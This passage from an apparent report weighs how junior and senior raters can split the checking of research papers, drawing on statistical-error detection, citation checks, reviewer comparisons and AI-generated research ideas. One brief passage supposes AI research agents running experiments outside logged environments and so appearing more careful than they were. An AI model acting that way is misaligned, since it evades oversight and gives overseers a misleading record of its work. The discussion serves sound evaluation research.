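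The adjusted p-values cause a worse problem. Suppose a researcher runs three tests and gets a p-value of 0.01 on one of them. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment, multiplies it by three, so a careful researcher reports 0.03. statcheck recomputes 0.01 and flags the result, but it passes a careless researcher who reports 0.01 uncorrected. Nuijten and colleagues thought such false alarms would be rare, since only 0.3% of their articles contained the word "Bonferroni". But the 49 articles checked by hand included 11 adjusted results, so searching for that word probably missed many corrections.

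Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, argues that nobody should use the program. He fed it 187 short test strings and found that trivial differences in format, such as a semicolon instead of a comma, made it skip a result. It also treated other squared statistics, such as R², as chi-square tests and flagged them. His examples show how statcheck can fail, but not how often it fails in real papers. He has also written a rival tool for extracting statistics.

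An assisted rater can deal with many of these faults. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* ran statcheck on 394 papers, then checked every flagged result against the paper itself for corrections, one-sided tests and misreadings, such as a comma in place of a decimal point. A junior rater could do the same, and could also type in the results from tables that the program can't read. The program leaves those results out of its report, so nobody would otherwise notice errors in them.

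Some journals already use statcheck. PsychOpen, a non-profit publisher, introduced it as a quality check. Nature's *'Spell-Checker for Statistics' Reduces Errors in the Psychology Literature* describes a study by Michèle Nuijten, who developed statcheck. She compared the errors in two psychology journals before and after they added it to peer review, and also looked at two journals that had never adopted it. The results suggest that statcheck significantly reduced errors. The evidence is limited because the study covered only four journals, which chose for themselves whether to adopt it. Böschen adds that journals that require statcheck push authors to write results in a form it can read, which could itself affect an error count that relies on statcheck.

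Few journals outside psychology use the format that statcheck needs, so it would find little to check in most alignment papers. A junior rater can still check the arithmetic by recomputing a confidence interval from the number of correct answers, or by using an AI system to find every test in a paper and write a short script that recomputes them all. A rater who uses the AI system would then have to compare the numbers it extracted with the paper, since a misread number produces a false alarm.

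### Impossible averages

The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised, needs even less information. It relies on the fact that the mean of a given number of whole numbers can take only certain values. Suppose 28 people rate something on a whole-number scale from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18, and a total of 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so either the reported mean or the reported number of people is wrong.

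The test works best on small samples. With n ratings, the possible means are 1/n apart, so for n below 100 only about n of every 100 two-decimal values can occur. If a typing error replaced the mean of 28 ratings with a random value, the test would catch it about 72% of the time. With 80 ratings it would catch only 20%, and with 100 or more it catches nothing.

The same reasoning applies to accuracy figures in AI research. If a paper reports that a model got 95.8% of 40 questions right, a rater can see that no single run could produce that figure, since 38 correct answers would be 95.0% and 39 would be 97.5%. But the authors may have averaged three runs, and 115 correct answers out of 120 is 95.8%. So the rater has to know what the authors averaged before calling a number impossible.

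The hard part for a program is finding the mean, the sample size and whether the answers were whole numbers. These facts often appear in different parts of a paper, and some participants may have dropped out during the study. A junior rater who has learned to read a methods section can collect them, and the calculation then takes seconds.

### When the arithmetic is right but the statistics are wrong

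These checks show whether the reported numbers are compatible with one another, but not whether the authors chose a suitable test. In the invented paper about the lie-detecting probe, the probe classified 380 of 400 answers correctly. Suppose a simpler classifier that uses only the words gets 372 of the same 400 right. A test that treats these as results from two separate groups of answers gives a p-value of 0.23, so the probe's advantage could easily be due to chance.

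But both methods classified the same 400 answers, so the right test uses only the answers where one method was right and the other was wrong. If the probe alone was right on 10 and the simpler classifier alone was right on 2, the p-value is 0.04. If those numbers were 30 and 22, it would be 0.33. The difference in accuracy is eight answers in both cases, so a rater can't work out the p-value from the published accuracy figures and would need the individual predictions.

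Recomputing the first p-value would confirm that 0.23 was calculated correctly, but it wouldn't reveal that the test was the wrong one to use. A junior rater could still catch the mistake if the rubric included checking whether both methods were evaluated on the same test cases and, if so, whether the analysis used a paired test.

Choosing comparisons after seeing the results is harder to detect. A probe can read activations from any of a model's many layers. If the authors try 20 layers and none of them carries any useful signal, the chance that at least one comparison still gives a p-value below 0.05 is

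1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

assuming that the comparisons are independent. If the paper says that the authors tried 20 layers, a junior rater can apply the correction. If the paper mentions only the successful one, its text contains nothing to correct.

Raters can check for this problem if the authors made a record of their plans before they saw the results. Researchers in some fields do this by registering their hypotheses and planned analyses. The TARG Meta-Research Group and Collaborators, in *Discrepancy review*, tested whether it was feasible to give journals an extra reviewer specifically to compare the registration with the manuscript and look for undisclosed changes. Much of that job is comparing two documents line by line, which would suit a junior rater. Someone more experienced may still have to decide whether a change biased the result.

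When AI agents do the research, their logs may provide a better record than a registration. If the developer saves every command an agent runs, a junior rater can count the layers the agent tried and compare that count with the number reported in the paper. The count would miss any experiments the agent ran outside the logged environment, making the agent look more careful than it was.

Raters also need some judgment to decide whether the sample supports the claim. A rater can easily see that the probe paper's abstract refers to language models in general while its experiments used three small ones. But judging how far the result extends to other models requires knowing what researchers have learned about how such models differ.

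Some medical journals divide the work differently, by asking a specialist statistician to review papers alongside the usual reviewers. In a split evaluation, the statistician could write the items about independence, pairing and multiple tests once, and then see only the papers where a junior rater's answers point to a problem. This would work best where most of the serious mistakes are familiar. A useful trial would give the same manuscripts, with known mistakes in their analyses, to statisticians, ordinary reviewers and junior raters with the statisticians' checklist.

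### Fabricated references

Citations raise three separate questions: whether the cited work exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether it was a fair choice among the available sources.

The first has become pressing because language models sometimes invent references that look real. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the company's program flagged references it couldn't find on the web or in academic databases, and that its experts then checked each flag by hand. They confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Each of the 53 papers had passed three to five reviewers.

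In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all the papers from three major language processing conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that doesn't exist. Most of these were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference they studied.

Both analyses count only the fabrications the researchers found, so the true numbers may be higher. They also don't show that the check is difficult, because reviewers may have missed the fabricated references by never looking them up. That is understandable when a paper has dozens of references and the reviewer has a few hours.

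If senior raters don't check citations now, giving that job to junior raters won't save the seniors any time. In the formula for the savings claim, c includes only the work that seniors currently do. The split would make the evaluation more thorough, but it would take some of the junior raters' time. The same may be true of recomputing p-values.

This check is easy to write down as a procedure. The rater searches for the exact title, follows any link or identifier to see whether it leads to the same work, and then looks in the journal's contents or the authors' publication lists. The rater should mark a failed search as "not found" rather than "fabricated", because databases omit some old or obscure works. GPTZero's experts had to separate invented references from genuine archival sources and works that the databases hadn't indexed yet. A program can check every paper first, leaving the rater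 only a few references to look up.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Medical researchers have studied the second question for four decades. They call this kind of mistake a quotation error, even if the author paraphrased the source. In a major error, the source doesn't support the claim at all. For example, one article checked in a 1985 study made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error distorts a detail, as when an author wrote "42 patients" but the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

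*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of references had some error and 11.9% had a major one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and references, and its estimates were lower, at 16.9% for all errors and 8.0% for major ones.

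The drop reflects a change in how the error rate was calculated. The 2015 review mostly divided errors by references, while the 2025 review divided them by quotations. A paper cites each reference about 1.56 times on average, so 100 references produce 156 quotations. If raters find 25 errors among them, that is 25% of the references but only 16% of the quotations. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the older studies' rates per quotation, they got 17.0% and found no sign of improvement over time. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* reports a similar rate of 14.5% after recalculating earlier studies' results.

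Raters agreed fairly well about these errors. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 in the seven of the 46 studies that reported it. Raters may agree less about minor errors, such as a slightly inaccurate paraphrase, than about major ones, such as citing a source that has nothing to do with the claim. Jergas and Baethge found only one study that reported agreement for each kind separately, and its kappa for minor errors was 0.26.

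Raters may need to agree on a convention even for simple citations. Jergas and Baethge give the example of a sentence that says psychiatrists have long debated some question and then lists references. Strictly, the author should cite a source saying the debate has been long, but in their earlier work Jergas and Baethge accepted references that were only examples of the debate. Two raters who hadn't discussed this could mark the same citation differently even if both had read the source correctly.

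This is promising for junior raters, but it isn't a direct test of them. Most of the studies used two independent raters, and the 2025 review doesn't compare raters with different amounts of training. An undergraduate might do as well as a rater with more training on a number from an abstract, but much worse on a technical claim that depends on how the cited experiment worked. A rubric could ask junior raters to copy the passage that supports each claim, and to pass the item on if they can't find one or aren't sure it supports the claim well enough.

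A paper with 50 references would have about 78 quotations, six of them with major errors at the medical rate. If a reviewer checks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one major error is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

so a paper with six serious misquotations would escape that spot check about four times in ten. At ten minutes each, checking all 78 would take 13 hours. At the $13.45 an hour that the Cornell lab paid its students in 2021, this would cost about $175, compared with nearly $2,000 for a researcher at $150 an hour. An AI system that finds the relevant passage could shorten the job considerably, provided that the rater still reads the passage in the original document.

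Quotation errors often affect important points. Baethge and Jergas cite an earlier study in which 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the paper's message and 74% were moderately important. But they point out that a claim may still be true even if the author cited the wrong paper for it.

### Whether the source was a fair choice

An author can cite only real papers, describe each one accurately, and still mislead the reader by leaving others out. Suppose five earlier studies tested probes for lying, and two found them useful while three did not. If the invented paper cites only the two successes, every citation passes both earlier checks. To notice the problem, a rater has to know about the other three studies or search for them, then judge whether they were good enough to deserve a mention.

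Baethge and Jergas leave this question out of their review. They note that authors may prefer sources that are familiar, easy to get or published in prestigious journals. None of the 46 studies they reviewed counted missing citations, which they describe as harder to investigate. An accurate citation also doesn't help if the cited study was wrong.

A junior rater can search for studies on the same question and list those that the paper omits. A senior rater could then decide in minutes whether the paper's selection of studies was fair. This check depends on how well the junior rater searches, and so does checking a paper's claim to be new by searching for earlier work.

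### American law reviews

Students edit most American law reviews, and they have long both checked citations and chosen which articles to publish. They go through an accepted article's footnotes, often hundreds of them, find the sources, and check whether each one supports the sentence and whether the citation is formatted correctly.

Legal scholars have often criticised the second arrangement. Students with a year or two of legal training have to judge whether an article contributes something new to a field they may never have studied, and critics suspect that students rely on the author's reputation or university instead. Checking footnotes requires much less knowledge of the field, because the student can compare the sentence with its source.

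Law reviews show that a journal can organise students to check every citation. To measure the students' accuracy, researchers could use the method of the medical studies. They would have two people independently recheck each footnote in a random sample from published articles, then compare the error rate with that of journals where nobody checks the footnotes. They could also compare manuscripts before and after the students' work, since drafts that had few errors to begin with would make the students look more accurate than they are.

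### Which checks each rater can do

The table lists who could do each check and the supporting evidence. "Not measured" means no study discussed in this section measured it.

| Check | Junior rater | Assisted rater | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the p-value match its test? | Probably, with a calculator; not measured | Yes; researchers reviewed every statcheck flag for 394 papers, though nobody measured their accuracy | Partly; statcheck finds about 60% of tests and raises false alarms |
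| Is the mean possible? | Probably, for small samples; not measured | Probably; not measured | The sum is easy, but finding the inputs is hard; not measured |
| Does the test suit the design, and does the sample support the claim? | Only the mistakes on a checklist; not measured | Not measured | statcheck doesn't address either question |
| Did the authors choose comparisons afterwards? | Perhaps, if a registration or full log exists; not measured | Not measured | statcheck can't detect this |
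| Does the cited work exist? | Probably; not measured | Yes; GPTZero's experts confirmed 100 fabricated references that its program had flagged | It can flag references, but a person should confirm them |
| Does the source support the claim? | Probably for major errors; raters' kappa averaged 0.73, but not for juniors specifically | Probably faster; not measured | Not measured |
| Was the source a fair choice? | Can list what the paper omits, but a senior rater has to judge it; not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

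## Do senior raters judge novelty and importance better than junior ones?

Splitting an evaluation by rank makes sense if junior raters can check code, statistics and citations about as well as senior raters but are much worse at judging novelty and importance. The studies of code, statistics and citations are evidence about the first assumption. The second would be wrong if juniors judged novelty and importance as well as seniors do, and then a journal or an AI developer could give them whole papers to rate. It would also be wrong if nobody judged these things well, in which case seniors would use the time they save to produce more ratings of little value.

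In a direct test, senior and junior raters would score the same papers on novelty and importance, and their scores would be compared with a right answer. The right answer for importance may take years to emerge, so researchers have mostly compared average scores, agreement between raters, or other people's opinions of the reviews.

### Scores by rank at NIPS 2016

In 2016, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) received 2,425 submissions and asked reviewers to score each one from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) compared 6,335 reviews by senior researchers such as faculty, 3,938 by junior researchers such as postdocs, and 3,354 by PhD students. The students come closest to junior raters, although about three quarters of them were volunteers from among the submitting authors and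 so had some research experience.

The table gives the differences between the groups' averages in standard deviations. A minus sign means that the first group's average was lower.

| | Senior vs junior researchers | Senior researchers vs students | Junior researchers vs students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Novelty | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Impact | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
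| Clarity | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Confidence in own review | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

None of the differences in the four scores is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest, on novelty, is about 0.05 points on the five-point scale. Raters' confidence, however, clearly rises with rank.

These averages are evidence against junior reviewers' reputation for harshness. But similar averages don't show that students judge as accurately as professors. Suppose that five of ten papers deserve a 4 for novelty and the other five deserve a 2. If one reviewer scores all ten correctly and another gives the less novel papers 4s and the more novel papers 2s, both have an average of 3 and the same spread, even though the second is wrong about every paper.

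Agreement between reviewers is more informative. Shah and colleagues took pairs of papers that the same two reviewers had scored and counted how often both reviewers put the papers in the same order. They did this separately for invited reviewers, 60% of whom were senior researchers, and for volunteers, 70% of whom were students. Agreement did not differ significantly between the two groups on any of the four criteria. However, the volunteers provided only 49 usable comparisons on novelty and 37 on impact, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Shah and colleagues also point out that nobody knows which papers the conference should have accepted.

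### Reviews by selected and mentored novices

Researchers can also ask experienced people to judge the reviews instead of comparing scores. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) did this at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*. They recruited master's students, early PhD students and recent graduates, mostly from five American universities, and first tested each candidate with a review of one of 19 unpublished papers. Of the 134 who handed in a review, the team chose the 52 whose reviews most impressed the readers. The readers included many of the papers' authors. Only 12% of those chosen would have met the conference's usual requirements for volunteers.

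The novices then reviewed real submissions, with a senior researcher to answer their questions. They also got examples of how to lead a discussion, extra reminders, and a request to fix common problems in their drafts, such as writing about the authors instead of the paper. All this mentoring took about half as much work as one meta-reviewer's job. (A meta-reviewer is a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of about 20 submissions.)

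Meta-reviewers rated reviews from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations) without knowing which reviewers were novices. The novices averaged 2.26 and the main pool 2.08. Even the subgroup the organisers had invited, mostly for their experience or past performance, averaged 2.11.

The novices had some advantages. They reviewed three papers each, compared with an average of 5.4 for other reviewers, and the papers they reviewed matched their interests better. Nobody had defined "quality" for the meta-reviewers, and Stelmakh and colleagues warn that the length of the reviews may have influenced their judgments. The novices' reviews were two-thirds longer than the rest.

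Because the students were selected, the experiment shows that a conference can find students who review well, but it is weak evidence about students in general. The main pool also included self-nominated researchers, mostly early in their careers, who had passed no reviewing test and received no special mentoring. They averaged 2.02, slightly below the invited reviewers. However, Stelmakh and colleagues cite an analysis of NeurIPS 2020 in which first-time reviewers wrote higher-rated reviews than people who had reviewed for major conferences before, perhaps because people try harder the first time.

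The meta-reviewers gave each review a single rating, so a student who found an error in a proof but misjudged the paper's importance could still have earned a 3. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that junior reviewers could examine technical details such as proofs while senior researchers judge impact, but their experiment doesn't test this split.

### What authors think of their reviews

The 2025 conference on Mining Software Repositories, a branch of software engineering, gave most submissions two regular reviewers and one junior reviewer. Of the 110 junior reviewers, 72% were PhD students, and the organisers preferred students late in their degree. Tantithamthavorn, Novielli and colleagues (2025), in *Blended PC Peer Review Model*, asked authors to rate the reviews they had received, without telling them which reviewer was junior. Authors rated 30 of 43 junior reviews (70%) as good or better,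 compared with 38 of 65 regular reviews (58%). With so few ratings, the difference could easily be due to chance. Only 75 of 426 authors answered the survey. Junior reviewers also had only one paper each to read, while regular reviewers had two to four.

Authors' satisfaction is also a weak measure of whether a review is correct. Authors who don't know about a mistake in their paper won't mark a reviewer down for missing it, and they may resent a reviewer who finds it. This kind of resentment affected ratings at ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile. Astronomers who applied for telescope time rated the comments on their proposals, and they tended to give higher ratings when the reviewer had ranked their proposal well (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026, *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*).

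Junior and regular reviewers did differ in one way at the software conference. On three papers, the two regular reviewers disagreed and the junior reviewer would not take a side. The chairs attributed this to a lack of confidence and added a fourth reviewer. The junior reviewers knew the topics and methods of those papers well, so they apparently did not lack knowledge. A junior rater's written report may therefore be more useful than the same person's contribution to a discussion with senior colleagues.

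### How far students and professors agree at ALMA

ALMA receives about 1,700 proposals a year and can grant only a fraction of the time astronomers request. Since 2021, most teams that submit a proposal have had to name one member, who can be a student, as a reviewer. Each reviewer ranks ten other proposals from best to worst. Because the research hasn't been done yet, ranking proposals is closer to judging whether a direction is promising than to checking a result.

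In 2025, ALMA replaced the astronomers' ratings of comments with a better test. It asked 228 reviewers to rate comments that other people had written on proposals they had also reviewed, and hid the ranks and the writers' career stage. The reviewers rated 54% of the comments high quality, 36% adequate and 10% low quality. The ratings were similar whether the writers were students, postdocs or senior researchers, and hardly depended on how well the writers said they knew the topic. The last result is surprising if the ratings measure whether the comments were correct, but high quality was defined as clear, specific and constructive feedback, which can still be wrong.

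Carpenter and Corvillón also measured how often two reviewers put the same two proposals in the same order. They would do so 50% of the time by chance, and the actual rate was between 55.7% and 56.9% for every combination of career stages. It was lowest between students and the most senior reviewers, but only by about one percentage point.

These rates allow a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two reviewers pick it with probabilities q₁ and q₂, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

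P = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

If senior reviewers were right 75% of the time and students 60%, seniors would agree with one another on 62.5% of pairs and students on 52%. ALMA's agreement rates are much closer together. If two reviewers are equally accurate, agreement of 55.7% corresponds to an accuracy of 67%, and 56.9% to 69%. On these assumptions, accuracy differs very little between the ranks.

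However, the assumption that raters make independent mistakes is doubtful, because astronomers of every rank may overrate the same fashionable topics. Carpenter and Corvillón did not compare the rankings with the discoveries astronomers later made using the telescope.

Until 2021, panels made up mostly of senior researchers evaluated the proposals. Before meeting, two panelists agreed on about 56% or 57% of pairs, no more often than the present mix of students and professors does. After discussion they agreed on 63% to 71%. They may have corrected one another's mistakes, or some may have given way to more confident colleagues.

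### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Researchers can check predictions about a claim by trying to replicate it. Forecasters read the claim and predict whether a new study will support it, and researchers then run the study. In the repliCATS project, participants estimate the probability that a claim will replicate, discuss the claim in a small group, and estimate again.

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare beginners with people who had more experience of evaluating quantitative social science. Both groups assessed 100 claims, and the project ran 29 replications that were large enough to be informative. After discussion, beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and experienced participants 61%. On a measure of accuracy that also takes account of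 the probabilities, beginners scored 0.58 and experienced participants 0.57, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Experience did not help here, but the test was hard. With 29 claims, the gap between 69% and 61% is only about two claims. Nearly two-thirds of the replications succeeded, so someone who always predicted success would have done about as well as either group. Neither group had specialist knowledge of all the topics, so the study tests the effect of general experience in research methods, not long experience in one field. Beginners changed their estimates more after discussion, which fits the lower confidence seen among junior reviewers.

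The table adds the earlier forecasts that Marcoci and colleagues summarise.

| Forecasters | What they forecast | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers from graduate students to professors, betting in prediction markets | 103 published results | 73% |
| Researchers, in markets and surveys | 22 tests of established theories in new settings | 50% |
| Authors of similar papers, with 89.5 publications on average | 5 mouse studies in cancer biology | 30% |
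| Laypeople and first-year students, given a short description | 27 published studies | 59% |
| Laypeople and first-year students, also told how strong the statistical evidence was | The same 27 studies | 67% |
| repliCATS beginners | 29 claims from preprints | 69% |
| repliCATS experienced participants | 29 claims from preprints | 61% |

The forecasters with the longest publication records did worst, but they faced only five studies, none of which replicated, so any optimism lowered their scores sharply. Some sets of findings were much easier to predict than others, so the rows don't rank the forecasters. The repliCATS process scored 84% in a validation study in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, far above either group's result on the preprints. In a large project across the social sciences, only about half of the findings held up (Dolan, 2026, *Only about half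 of social science findings held up when retested*), so someone who always predicted success would have scored about 50%.

Two rows of the table are directly comparable. Telling laypeople how strong the statistical evidence was raised their accuracy from 59% to 67%. A junior rater or a program can supply much of that information, so checking the evidence first may improve anyone's later judgment. Discussion can also help. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that individual accuracy varied and that learning from the group made predictions more accurate overall.

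The answer key can also be wrong. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found that an original study and a single replication often contain too little information to tell whether the replication succeeded. Errors in the key make good and bad forecasters look more alike. If the key is wrong 15% of the time, at random, a forecaster who is right about 80% of findings will appear to score 71%, and one who is right about 70% will appear to score 64%. The ten-point gap shrinks to seven, which a small study would probably miss.

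Most importantly, these forecasts concern soundness, and even a trivial finding can replicate. The results suggest that inexperienced people can do about as well as experienced ones at a task with no written procedure, but don't show who recognises important work.

### Agreement about soundness and about importance

If raters agreed about soundness and disagreed about importance, that would at least support treating the two differently. NIPS 2016 reviewers scored each paper on quality, novelty and impact, so their scores could be used to check this. But Shah and colleagues tested whether agreement differed between the two pools of reviewers, not whether it differed between criteria.

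Comparing different studies suggests that raters agree much more on whether a source supports a claim than on how to rank proposals. The medical researchers who checked sources against claims had an average kappa of 0.73. Correcting ALMA's 56% agreement for chance in the same way gives about 0.12. However, much of this gap could be due to the difficulty of the tasks, since the ALMA reviewers had to rank competent proposals, while a citation that doesn't support its claim at all is often easy to recognise.

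Some results don't fit the expected pattern. Raters agreed poorly about minor citation errors, and student assessors gave quite different reproducibility scores to the same economics paper. The three experts who assessed AI-written social science agreed fairly well, even though deciding whether a causal strategy is credible takes considerable judgment. Agreement seems to depend on how clearly the question is defined, as well as on whether it concerns soundness.

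A reanalysis of the NIPS scores could compare how much reviewers agree on each criterion for the same papers. But a reviewer who likes a paper's idea may score it highly on every criterion, which would make agreement look similar across criteria. Having different reviewers score each criterion would avoid this.

### Judges and papers on H1 Connect

The largest body of evidence on importance comes from H1 Connect, a website where invited experts recommend published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 of these ratings by 12,649 judges. They treated each rating as a sum:

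rating = overall average + paper effect + judge effect + remainder

The paper effect is high for papers that tend to get high ratings from any judge, and the judge effect is high for generous judges. Differences between judges explained 26% of the variance in ratings, and differences between papers 18%. In this model, two judges who rate the same paper share only the paper effect, so their ratings would correlate at 0.18.

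Differences in generosity are fairly easy to correct, since an organiser can subtract each judge's average. That would raise the correlation to 0.18 / 0.74, or about 0.24. The remaining disagreement is harder to correct. Ward and colleagues fitted a larger model that included the labels judges attach to papers, such as "new finding" or "technical advance", and let each judge value those labels differently. In that model, judges accounted for 61% of the variance, and papers and journals together for 7%. If judges differ this much in what they value, two careful experts can understand a paper equally well and still rate it differently.

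The exact shares should be treated with caution. Judges choose which papers to recommend, so a judge who recommends only exceptional work will look generous. Judges also assign the labels, so the larger model partly explains one of a judge's opinions by another. Most papers had only one judge, with an average of about 1.2 ratings per paper, which makes the judge's effect hard to separate from the paper's. However, Ward and colleagues found the same general pattern when they repeated the analysis on papers with at least two judges.

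The site also contains only papers that somebody recommended, and raters agree less when all the work is fairly good. For example, among the 30% of NIPS submissions with the highest average scores, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better barely more often than they would have by chance.

The H1 Connect analysis doesn't separate judges by rank, so it can't show whether senior raters are better than junior ones. It does show that experts with long records still differ in their judgments. A developer who used one senior rater's view of importance as the reference would partly be measuring that person's preferences.

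### Where this leaves the assumption

Students and postdocs give about the same average scores as senior researchers, and a conference can select and mentor novices whose reviews senior colleagues rate highly. These findings are reasonably solid, but they don't show that the novices judged novelty or importance correctly. Senior researchers may still judge both better. ALMA's figures are evidence against seniors having a large advantage in ranking proposals, provided that reviewers' mistakes are mostly independent. The comparison at NIPS was too small to detect a moderate advantage. Most of the reviewers were PhD students or above, so the case for having undergraduates judge importance is even weaker.

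The replication forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but only for soundness. None of the comparisons of reviewers by rank checked judgments of novelty or importance against what later happened to the work. The NIPS papers are now ten years old, so researchers could compare each rank's impact scores with how often other people later used the methods. They would have to compare accepted papers with one another, since acceptance itself brings attention, and allow for popular methods not always being the best.

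## Can novelty, importance and research taste be broken down further?

The comparisons by rank treated novelty and importance as single scores. But a rater who calls an idea new has usually worked out what earlier work exists and whether the idea differs from it enough to count. A junior rater can work on the first question by searching for earlier work. Importance and research taste also have parts that someone can look up now or check later. Each part that a junior rater can take over leaves less for a senior rater to judge.

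### Searching for earlier work

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had researchers rate proposals in natural language processing without knowing which ones an AI system had written. The raters judged the AI's proposals more novel than those of human experts.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 NLP researchers to presume that AI-written documents were copied and to look for the originals. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals generated with the 2024 team's code, and 14 were examples that earlier teams had published to demonstrate their systems. A score of 1 meant that the idea was completely original. A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier works without credit, and a 5 meant that the method matched that of one or two earlier papers step for step.

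Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers who wrote the suspected originals. These researchers confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%), including five of the 14 published examples. The share rises to 36% if it includes the cases where nobody could reach the researchers.

The study included no proposals written by people, so it can't show whether AI systems copy more than people do. Experts who presume copying may also see it too readily. When the original authors replied to a suspicion of copying, they upheld it about two times in three. In the other six cases, their replies lowered the score to a 3 or a 2. The search had found a related paper in each of these cases, and the disagreement was about whether the new method differed enough from it. The most common score was a 3, which means a decent similarity without an exact match, and someone still has to judge the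 difference in documents like these.

Of the experts, 69% were PhD students or recent graduates, which suggests that finding the earlier work doesn't take a long career. But they worked on topics they had named as their expertise, and an undergraduate might not know which papers to look at.

Software did worse. The 2024 team's system already included a check that searched a database for similar papers and had a language model compare them with each proposal. The check discarded only about 1% of proposals, and the documents that later scored a 5 had passed this kind of check. These tools used 2024 models, and current ones may do better. An assisted rater would still be wise to run separate searches, especially since *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews focus too little on novelty and too much on technical validity.

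### Ratings before and after the work was done

Carrying out the ideas exposed another weakness in the blind ratings from 2024. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either an AI system or a human expert. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

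| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas had led on all four scores but afterwards trailed slightly on all four. With 43 projects, none of the later differences is statistically significant, but the much larger drop for AI ideas is significant on every score.

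The effectiveness score probably fell because reviewers could now see results. The fall in novelty is harder to explain, since the methods were the same. Different people gave the later scores, but this was also true for the human ideas, which kept their novelty scores. Perhaps reviewers call a proposal novel partly because it sounds ambitious, and lower the score once they see the finished project. If so, a novelty score given without a literature search mostly reflects a first impression.

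### Machine-checked proofs of Erdős problems

These questions are easier to separate in mathematics, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. In the programming language Lean, a checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. The remaining questions are whether the result is new and whether it matters.

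Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. But a problem listed as open may already have a solution that nobody has noticed. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that solutions are scattered across the literature, and that someone may have solved a problem decades ago in a paper that most mathematicians have forgotten.

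In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system, Aristotle, translated them into Lean. The proof of Problem 397 was correct, but according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), school students had already been asked to prove the same result in a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

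KoishiChan, a forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI systems were said to have solved, searched for one to Erdős Problem 728 and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution found, but says that one may exist. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as minor and says that known methods were enough to solve it. Lean verified that the proof was correct, the search made it likely that the result was new, and mathematicians judged that it wasn't very important.

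Earlier solutions turn up often enough that a literature search is always worth doing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study that classified 13 problems as addressed, of which five had seemingly new solutions and eight already had solutions in the literature. It also cites a public wiki of AI work on Erdős problems, which lists around 60 cases where an AI system worked largely alone and nobody has identified comparable literature, and around 25 more where someone found comparable literature afterwards. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) treats the solved problems in its own list as claims, because some may turn out to overlap with earlier work.

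How much a failed search proves depends on who did the searching. Suppose that 30% of apparently new results have a precedent, which is roughly the share on the wiki, and that a searcher finds an existing precedent 80% of the time. After a failed search, the probability that a precedent exists is

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.08

If a searcher who finds only 30% of precedents finds none, the probability that one exists is 0.23, hardly lower than before the search. An organiser could measure junior raters' success rates by giving them results with known precedents and counting how many they find. A senior rater who knows a junior's rate can decide whether to search again.

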